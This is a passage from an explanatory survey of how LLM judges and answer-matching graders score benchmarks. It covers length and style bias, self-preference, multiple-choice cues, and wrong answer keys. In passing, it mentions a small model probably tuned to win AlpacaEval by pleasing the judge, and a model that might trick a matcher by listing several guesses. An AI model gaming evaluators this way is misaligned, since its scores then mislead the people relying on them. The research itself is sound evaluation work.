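Correcting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07 the gain could be due to chance. Among 20 top models, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, found a lower correlation of 0.91 for the corrected AlpacaEval, about the same as for MT-Bench, and 0.94 for its own new benchmark, Arena-Hard.

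### When length carries content

An answer may be longer because it contains more information. If a user asks three questions and only one model answers all three, that model writes more and deserves to win, but the regression can attribute part of its lead to length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* develops this objection. It splits the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities, such as correctness, that don't depend on length, and information mass is the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length affected the verdict by changing the amount of information. If so, setting the length difference to zero also removes some of the credit the judge rightly gave. But judges don't reward only useful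 information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, tested padding and content separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was a version of the other padded to about 2.8 times its length without new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40%. The padding score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

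| Judge | Padding score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases. So they could all detect missing content, but three also rewarded padding. With only 50 pairs, the small negative score for Claude may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, and judges might respond differently to padding written by people.

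Another option is to equalise the lengths before judging. In a test on summaries of science articles, Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words and send each summary back to its author until it was within 10% of a target. Before this, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, and winners averaged 13 to 14 words more than losers. Afterwards, the longer summary won 57%, and the average gap was about one word. This method avoids having to predict what a judge would have preferred, but it changes the task, since choosing how much to write is part of answering well. The study also had no human preferences to compare against, so it can't show how much of the original 74% was deserved.

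Length correction also does not adjust for other features of style. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following.

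Human voters respond to style too. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for length and markdown in the Arena's votes, and the ranking of the models changed. Dubois and colleagues compared their results with an Arena ranking that had no such control. AlpacaEval's higher correlation with the Arena therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo valued length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters were indifferent to length.

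### Why choosing one's own answer proves little

GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and baseline, so any preference for its own answers would have lowered every other model's score. Dubois and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three judges ranked them in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also rated the other three models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only part of the 13-point difference could be self-preference.

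A judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. Suppose a judge and a rival answer 100 questions, exactly one of them is right on each, and the judge is right on 80. The judge picks its own answer on 76 of those 80, and on 12 of the 20 where the rival is right. It therefore picks its own answer 88 times, only 8 more than it should. The more serious problem is that it picks its own answer on 60% of the questions it got wrong.

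Researchers need a separate measure of quality to find such errors. The MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues used human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead used verdicts from three other LLMs for open-ended tasks, which is cheaper than collecting human votes but introduces those models' biases.

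Reference keys give a cleaner test of whether judges favour their own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 97% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

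Even the 86% doesn't prove self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their rerun of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% probability of being better, and other models' wrong answers 34%. That leaves a 20-point preference for its own answers, though from only 20 examples.

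Across reruns of four earlier studies, the control accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference varied widely. On AlpacaEval questions, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 5. A 2024 study had found that GPT-4 favoured its own news summaries, but here it rated its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points lower than those of other models.

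### Twenty models judge answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the largest spread of results in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. They counted two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with this classification on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample weighted toward close cases.

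Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the model picked the same answer in both orders. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model consistently chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
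| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear bias. Seven picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, even when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Most of the 13 more accurate judges were still biased. Six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured those of others by more than 8, and three fell in between.

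Yang and colleagues' baseline does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they argue that it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters the calculation twice, with each answer once as the designated one. Any general preference therefore cancels out of the baseline, which equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself. The results also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini. If they underrate a model's answers, that model will seem biased when it correctly prefers its own.

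Other recent results on whether judges favour their own answers are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks with images and text. Zarei and colleagues found none overall in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries.

A judge may also favour other models from its own family, which Yang and colleagues did not separate from self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this family preference with judges that never score their own answers. It also records the probability each judge assigns to an answer's text, because earlier work suggests that judges favour familiar text. If so, a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them.

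### Judged chat benchmarks in 2026

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. Its top entry is a community system built on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with a corrected win rate of 78.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. Such a small model probably scores that high in large part because it was tuned to produce the kind of answers the judge rates highly.

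Researchers still use the older benchmarks to study judges. Yang and colleagues took questions from AlpacaEval, as did Roytburg and colleagues, and Soumik tested judges against the human votes from MT-Bench. *Who Judges Matters* describes JudgeArena, a 2026 tool that lets evaluators swap one judge for another and keeps a detailed record of each run. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a newer competitor to Chatbot Arena that also ranks chatbots by human votes and controls for answer length, markdown and loading time.

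## Multiple-choice questions asked without the choices

Unlike AlpacaEval's instructions, which give its judge no key to check against, exam questions usually have a single right answer. Benchmark builders often make them multiple choice so that a program can mark them. In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues removed the options from such questions and tested answer matching, which compares a response with the correct option. It agreed with the ground truth far better than either multiple choice or judging without a reference, but the study used only questions with one right answer. Later work found that matching rejects many right answers when the key is incomplete.

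### Choosing an answer and producing one

Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question. A model that writes free text succeeds if its response is in A. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives the question with one member of A and several wrong answers, and succeeds if it picks the correct one. It only has to tell a correct answer apart from a few wrong ones, without having to produce one itself.

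Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of choosing, verifying and producing an answer by imagining a perfect solver for each task. A perfect verifier can tell whether any answer is correct, so it could pass every multiple-choice test by checking each option. A perfect chooser couldn't replace the verifier, because it assumes one option is right and would pick one even if all were wrong. Verifying is therefore strictly harder than choosing. Producing an answer can be harder still, since a verifier might have to check an enormous number of texts before finding a correct one. But if a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than verifying one.

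A judge without a reference key has to verify whether an answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on choosing, verifying and producing answers, and the models were much better at choosing. Their scores on the other two tasks were close, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. This suggests that marking an answer without a key is about as hard for a model as answering the question.

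### Guessing from the options alone

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick an option without seeing the question. They tested it on questions it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The tested model did slightly better on it than on MMLU, even though more options should make guessing harder. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, an older benchmark whose answers could also be guessed from the options. The cleaning reduced the problem for models that had no special training, but Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

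Some clues are easy to see. One biology question in MMLU-Pro asks which parts of a eukaryotic cell are missing from bacteria. The right option names six parts, while each of the nine wrong ones names three. In a question about entropy, nine options end in "J/K" and the right one is just "0".

The result shows that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't have to come from answering the questions. But it doesn't mean that models normally get 41% of their MMLU-Pro score this way. Some of the 41% is luck, and without special training Qwen3-4B reached only 23% when given only the options. A model that can read the question may also ignore clues in the options.

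Options can also affect the answer of a model that works through the problem. In the entropy question, where nitrogen gas slowly doubles its volume, Gemma 3 27B calculated the gas's own entropy change as 2.89 J/K when it had no options. When given options, it did almost the same calculation and then picked 3.2 J/K as the closest. Both answers are wrong because the question asks for the total change, which is zero, since the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. On another question, picking the closest option could turn a slightly wrong calculation into a right answer. Models also produce more text when they solve the problem and then compare the result with the options, so for the 17 models in the study, answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, even with the large DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher.

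### Mathematics problems that a program can mark

Chandak and colleagues first compared the methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A program can decide whether two mathematical expressions are equal, so the ground truth did not depend on a human or an LLM. They used answers from Qwen2.5-7B and measured each method's agreement with the ground truth using Scott's pi.

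| Method | Scott's pi with the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, picking the most probable option without seeing the list | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a reference-free judge | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Of the errors in standard multiple-choice scoring, 85% were false accepts, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong when it had to write its own answer. Among the LLM graders, having the reference answer mattered much more than model size. DeepSeek-V3 without the reference was a worse grader than Qwen3-1.7B with it, despite having about 400 times as many parameters.

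When the model judged each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But with both pass rates near one half, this variant's pi of 0.43 means that it agreed with the ground truth on only about 71% of the problems. The totals were close because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

### Human grades on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two of the study's researchers graded the answers by hand, because no program can reliably mark answers in ordinary language.

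When given a reference answer to match against, the larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without a reference agreed with the humans clearly less well, and multiple-choice scoring agreed even less. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the judges often accept an answer that looks right without examining it closely. A judge that can't solve the question may also be unable to spot the error, as the next section discusses.

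The human graders also used the key, because they could not be experts in every subject. Their grades therefore show whether a matcher applies the key as a person would, but not whether the key is right. If the key was wrong and a reference-free judge accepted a correct answer, the study counted that as a false accept.

The questions also suited answer matching unusually well. Without their options, many multiple-choice questions make no sense ("Which of the following is correct?") and others have several right answers. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 filter MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 5,500. From a sample of 800 of these, they kept the 493 that both graders judged to be specific enough and to have only one right answer. On GPQA-Diamond they kept 126 of 198. The filtering removed many of the law, psychology and history questions, so the results are better evidence about science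 and engineering. They don't cover translation, summaries or other tasks without a single right answer.

### Lower scores and a different order

Removing the options lowered accuracy on the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions by more than 20% across the 17 models, and the best model scored 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved as multiple choice can therefore still be difficult in free text.

The ranking of the models also changed. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues think they rose because companies tune such commercial models for chat, where users don't supply options. Switching the matcher between DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B did not change the ranking significantly.

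The study did not test whether a model could trick the matcher. The matcher's prompt lets a response include "additional possible correct answers", so a model that listed several guesses might be marked correct. The study recommends also reporting multiple-choice scores, since a model that did well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

Other graders with a key use different rules for such answers, so two benchmarks that both check answers against a key may not be equally strict. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) told GPT-4o to accept an answer if any part of it agreed with the key, unless the answer contradicted the key or matched a known wrong answer. On 235 responses, GPT-4o agreed with two of the study's authors 90% and 86% of the time, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.73. This agreement is good, but lower than Chandak and colleagues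 found on their filtered questions.

### Right answers missing from the key

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured the errors of an LLM judge that saw the reference answers. Of 624 answers to open-ended factual questions, the judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete.

Matching did much worse in this study than in the one by Chandak and colleagues. That could be because Feng and colleagues didn't restrict their questions to those with one right answer, and because their annotators looked up the facts instead of comparing each answer with the key.

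Feng and colleagues ran a second test on 998 new answers from EVOUNA, a collection in which older systems such as ChatGPT and New Bing answer trivia and search questions. Annotators labelled 400 of these answers, and the researchers weighted the labels to represent all 998. About 30% of the answers marked wrong in EVOUNA were factually right, while about 4% of those marked right were wrong.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
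|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Answer contains a reference | 6% | 28% |
| LLM judge with references, right or wrong | 3% | 20% |
| LLM judge with references, five-point scale | 7% | 16% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

Feng and colleagues propose a method called FactForm, which normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, it consults a short note of facts that another call to the model has compiled from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence which facts it finds. Compared with the right-or-wrong judge, FactForm withheld less than half as much credit from right answers but gave more than twice as much credit to wrong ones. Feng and colleagues ran the test themselves, though they settled the method and their criteria for success beforehand.

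A more capable judge can't solve this problem if it relies only on the references. In the earlier set of 624 answers, 26 were correct but labeled incorrect in EVOUNA. LLM judges with only the references scored these 26 answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

False rejects can also make a system too cautious. Some systems attach a confidence value to each answer and withhold answers that fall below a threshold. Feng and colleagues adjusted such values to fit exact-match labels. In their test set, exact match rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The adjusted values were more accurate than the original ones when measured against these labels, but less accurate when measured against human labels. At a threshold of 80%, the adjustment caused 57 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones to be withheld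 per 100 answers. On a second set of questions, the adjusted values were also less accurate against human labels, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Benchmark builders can find some of the gaps in an answer key by looking at the answers they reject. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that on certain questions many models gave the same answer, which was a valid synonym missing from the key. Somebody still has to check such answers, because models can also share a misconception.

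Even with the same key, a score can depend heavily on how the grader compares the answer with it. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tested what chatbots and memory systems remember from long conversations. It scored the same answers with an LLM judge that saw the reference and with a measure of shared words. On the English questions, Grok 4.1 Fast came third of 13 systems with the judge, at 79.6%, and last on shared words, with 23.3 out of 100. It probably wrote longer answers, since the shared-word measure penalizes every word that isn't in the reference.

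### SimpleQA and its grader

Benchmark builders can avoid many of these problems by writing questions for answer matching from the start. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second person answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.

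A ChatGPT model compares each response with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it. A response that names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored counts as incorrect, so listing guesses doesn't help.

Wei and colleagues did no formal study of the grader, but they read 300 marked responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two. Another check was more revealing. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues examined all 56:

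| What they found | Answers |
|---|---|
| The answer was right and the grader was wrong | 15 |
| The person gave an incomplete answer or contradicted their own source | 13 |
| The question or the key had a real problem | 28 |

One faulty question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015. From these cases, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. The estimate assumes that the grader did not wrongly accept any of the other 944 answers.

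The person was nearly always right, so although the grader rejected about 1.6% of the right answers, these made up more than a quarter of the answers it marked incorrect. GPT-4o scored 38%, so if the grader rejected its right answers at the same rate, they would make up about 1% of the answers marked incorrect. As models improve, a larger share of their recorded mistakes will be errors by the grader or in the key.

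Google researchers later revised both the questions and the grader in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). To find the grader's weak spots, they had it mark each response ten times with its randomness set high, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The difficult cases included right answers with extra information, approximate numbers and vague refusals.

The old prompt required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure. According to the key, 2,111,578 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532. Haas and colleagues therefore added an acceptable range to each numerical key where an approximate answer made sense, usually 1% or 5% either way. Removing or correcting questions whose sources disagreed had already raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted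 ones, from 54.0 to 56.5. Adding the ranges alone raised it to 58.4. The score fell to 55.6 on the final set of 1,000 questions because the last step removed questions that all the leading models could answer.

Some of the ranges are generous. The castle question asks for the exact number of visitors, but the new key would accept an answer 100,000 too low. Other ranges replace one judgment call with another. The key gives the length of a 1989 cycle race as 105 kilometres, but 103 now counts as correct.

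The new prompt also changed the rule for responses that name several candidates. If the response gives one as its final answer, the grader marks that one. Otherwise the response counts as not attempted. The revised paper doesn't report how often the new grader agrees with people.

### Wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level, from nearly 1,000 contributors. Of these, 24% are multiple choice and the rest have a short, exact answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). OpenAI's o3-mini compares each response with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. The official leaderboard from Scale Labs specifies the January 2025 version of o3-mini, so every model has the same judge.

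On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4%, so it would be a poor judge without the key. The paper's main text doesn't compare o3-mini's verdicts with human ones. Evidence from other exams suggests that the choice of judge model matters little once it has the answers. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial exams, uses GPT-5.1 as its grader, and regrading with Claude Opus 5.5 gave closely matching scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that a judge's capability made no difference when it had the rubric. With neither the rubric nor the official answer, the judges were far less reliable and gave higher scores.

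The answer keys are a bigger concern than the grader. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organization FutureHouse compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. According to The Decoder, the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

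The organizers' selection process probably made this worse. They accepted a question for human review only if leading models were marked wrong on it, and a question with a wrong key passes that test even when every model answers it correctly. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 bad ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% before any expert sees the questions.

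Wrong keys had little effect on the results when the benchmark appeared, because the best models scored below 15%. They affect the scores of stronger models more. If 29% of the keys in biology and chemistry are wrong, a model that answered every question in those subjects correctly would score about 71%.

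## Finance questions the judge cannot answer itself

Unlike the answer matchers in the previous section, a judge without a reference key has to work out the right answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges usually agreed with human experts far less on questions the judges had themselves got wrong. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped little, but a correct reference removed most of the drop in agreement.

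### The questions and the expert marks

Finance professionals wrote 80 conversations of two questions each for a new set called BFF-Bench. Most of these 160 questions require both a calculation and some knowledge of finance. Each took about an hour to write, and reviewers checked every reference answer at least twice.

Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for which GPT-4 had written the reference answers. They found that 15 of the references were wrong or inconsistent, and corrected them before using the questions. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that relied on the reference would have marked every correct answer wrong.

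Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, each answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and any mistake made an answer incorrect. Most graders were analysts with degrees in business or finance. The study left out 164 answers, or 14%, because the graders reached no consensus or settled on "not sure". Real benchmarks also contain such answers, so judges would probably agree with experts less often on them than in this study.

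All the models except Gemma then served as judges. They marked single answers as correct or incorrect and compared 604 pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Each judge received every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed, the result counted as a tie.

### Agreement on questions the judge got wrong

The judges had also been candidates, so the human marks showed which questions each judge had answered correctly. The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts on the pairwise task, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. "Own" means the judge received a reference answer it had written itself.

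| Judge | No reference: judge right | No reference: judge wrong | Own: judge right | Own: judge wrong | Human: judge right | Human: judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

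These figures come from the paper's first version. In the April 2026 revision, GPT-4o's kappa with its own reference is 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

When given a human reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.80 on the questions it had answered incorrectly itself. The experts' marks on these questions were therefore consistent enough for a judge to match. GPT-4o had marked them poorly without the reference because it lacked the right answer, not because they are harder for both people and models to mark.

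When each judge compared pairs of answers to questions it had got wrong, using its own reference lowered its kappa, although each drop is within the margin of error. Some of these pairs included the judge's own wrong answer, which a reference by the same model would tend to support. When the judges marked single answers to such questions, their own references slightly raised kappa for four of the five, but kappa stayed at 0.34 or below.

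The overall figures don't show this split. GPT-4o's pairwise kappa over all questions rose from 0.47 without a reference to 0.64 with a reference it wrote itself, but the whole gain came from the roughly 70% of the 200 questions that it answered correctly. Zheng and colleagues had recommended self-written references for MT-Bench after they reduced GPT-4's errors on math questions.

The choice of measure can also make a judge look better than it is. For single answers, the revised paper also reports F1, which combines the share of passed answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge passes. Without a reference, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.81 overall, 0.93 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.39 on the rest. But about 60% of the marked answers were right, so a program that passed everything would have scored about 0.75 overall. F1 also falls when fewer answers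 are right, as is likely on hard questions, so it exaggerates the gap between the two groups of questions. Kappa is a better guide. For the same judge and task, it was 0.62 on questions the judge had answered correctly and 0.21 on the rest.

Because such a judge errs mostly on hard questions, it can also miss the whole difference between two models. Suppose it correctly marks all answers to 90 of 100 questions and accepts every answer to the ten it can't solve. Models A and B both answer the 90 correctly, but A also solves six of the other ten and B solves two. The judge agrees with the experts on 94% of the 200 answers, yet it gives both models 100%.

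### A lease of telephones

One BFF-Bench conversation is about IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. The answer to its first question is that a company may use a simplified treatment for leases of cheap items, such as telephones, and spread the payments evenly over the lease as an expense. The second question applies this rule to a company that leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The task is to work out what appears in the company's accounts for the year to December 31, 2023.

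The payments add up to $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so that year's expense is 9/12 of $10,500, or $7,875. The company has paid $3,000 of that and records the other $4,875 as an expense it still owes.

The paper prints only the question and the key, so the following wrong answer is invented. A candidate model explains the rule for cheap items correctly, adds up the payments, divides by two and reports an expense of $10,500, of which $7,500 is still owed. It leaves out the adjustment for the lease beginning in April. Because every step shown is correct, a judge that reads the answer line by line may well find nothing wrong.

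A judge that solves the problem first will catch the mistake if it accounts for the nine months. If it leaves them out too, it will get $10,500, use that as the reference, and so pass the wrong answer and fail the correct $7,875. A judge given the human reference only has to recognize that $10,500 and $7,875 differ.

### Good, random and wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of references on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, to find out whether references help because people wrote them or because they are correct.

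| Reference given to the judge | Kappa on all these questions | Kappa where the judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and marked correct by humans | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The difference between the human references and the checked GPT-4o references is not statistically significant. This suggests that experts could check a model's answers instead of writing their own, which would be cheaper. The drawback is that judges using their own references were more likely to pass their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

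A small judge with a good reference can do better than a large one without one. On single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o with no reference and 0.52 for GPT-4o with a reference it wrote itself. The result only partly holds for pairs, although the paper's abstract presents it as general. Qwen's kappa on pairs was 0.56, higher than GPT-4o's without a reference (0.47) but lower than GPT-4o's with its own (0.64).

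The comparison also favours human references in one respect. The graders saw the same references as the judges and were told to mark "as if the reference is correct". If a reference contained an error, graders and judges would both follow it, and the study would count that as agreement. At least one reference gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24%, when the result is 33.26%. Both round to 33%, so this error probably changed no marks.

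The deliberately wrong references kept the style of the human-written ones but changed the final answer. They harmed grading more than unrelated references or no reference did, mainly by making judges mark correct answers wrong. The prompt had told the judges that the reference was always correct, so in most of these cases they were following instructions. GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference anyway. When one reference swapped the definitions of two retirement products, annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer.

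Later studies found that judges still follow wrong references. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had models mark physics answers without a reference solution, with the correct one and with a false one. Every model's marks were further from the human marks with the false solution than with none. On curriculum questions, Claude still ranked the answers fairly well, though its correlation with the human ranking was 0.72 instead of 0.89. A wrong reference may therefore distort a model's score more than its rank.

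*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values AI agents pass to software tools. The judges used a reference text that named the right value, and the researchers replaced only that value with a wrong one. On two of the three benchmarks, all four judges then accepted the right value less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and the wrong one more often, by 20 to 58 points.

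Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on a task with pairs of answers. When the judge was given a reference summary, however, it tended to flag correct sentences as errors. This effect was small and depended on the scoring method.

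### The judge as a solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the link between solving and judging into a formula. They assume that a judge without a reference solves the question itself and passes an answer only if it matches its own. Let c be the probability that the judge's solution is right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge then passes a right answer with probability c. It passes a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. The probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

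AUC = ½ · (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

With four options, a judge that solves 25% of the questions has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and one that solves 70% reaches 0.80. Free text allows so many wrong answers that the last term almost disappears, and a judge that solves 70% reaches 0.85. These values are upper limits, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, such as the $10,500 in the lease example.

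Chen and colleagues tested the limit with Claude Sonnet as the judge. On research mathematics questions with five options, it solved 27%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUC was 0.49, against a limit of 0.54. On factual questions it solved 57% and its AUC was 0.74, against a limit of 0.78. Four judges from other companies showed the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on the mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on the factual questions. The judge exceeded the limit in one of five comparisons, with Claude Haiku on GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers couldn't separate its skill at judging from the difficulty of the questions.

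The formula doesn't apply to every task, because checking an answer can be much easier than solving the problem if a wrong unit or one bad step is enough to show that the answer is wrong. The second and third sections after this one discuss this for mathematical proofs and software.

### Too generous without a reference

In practice, many weak judges are too lenient with free text. If they worked like the solver in the formula, they would reject nearly everything, because their own wrong answers would seldom match the candidate's.

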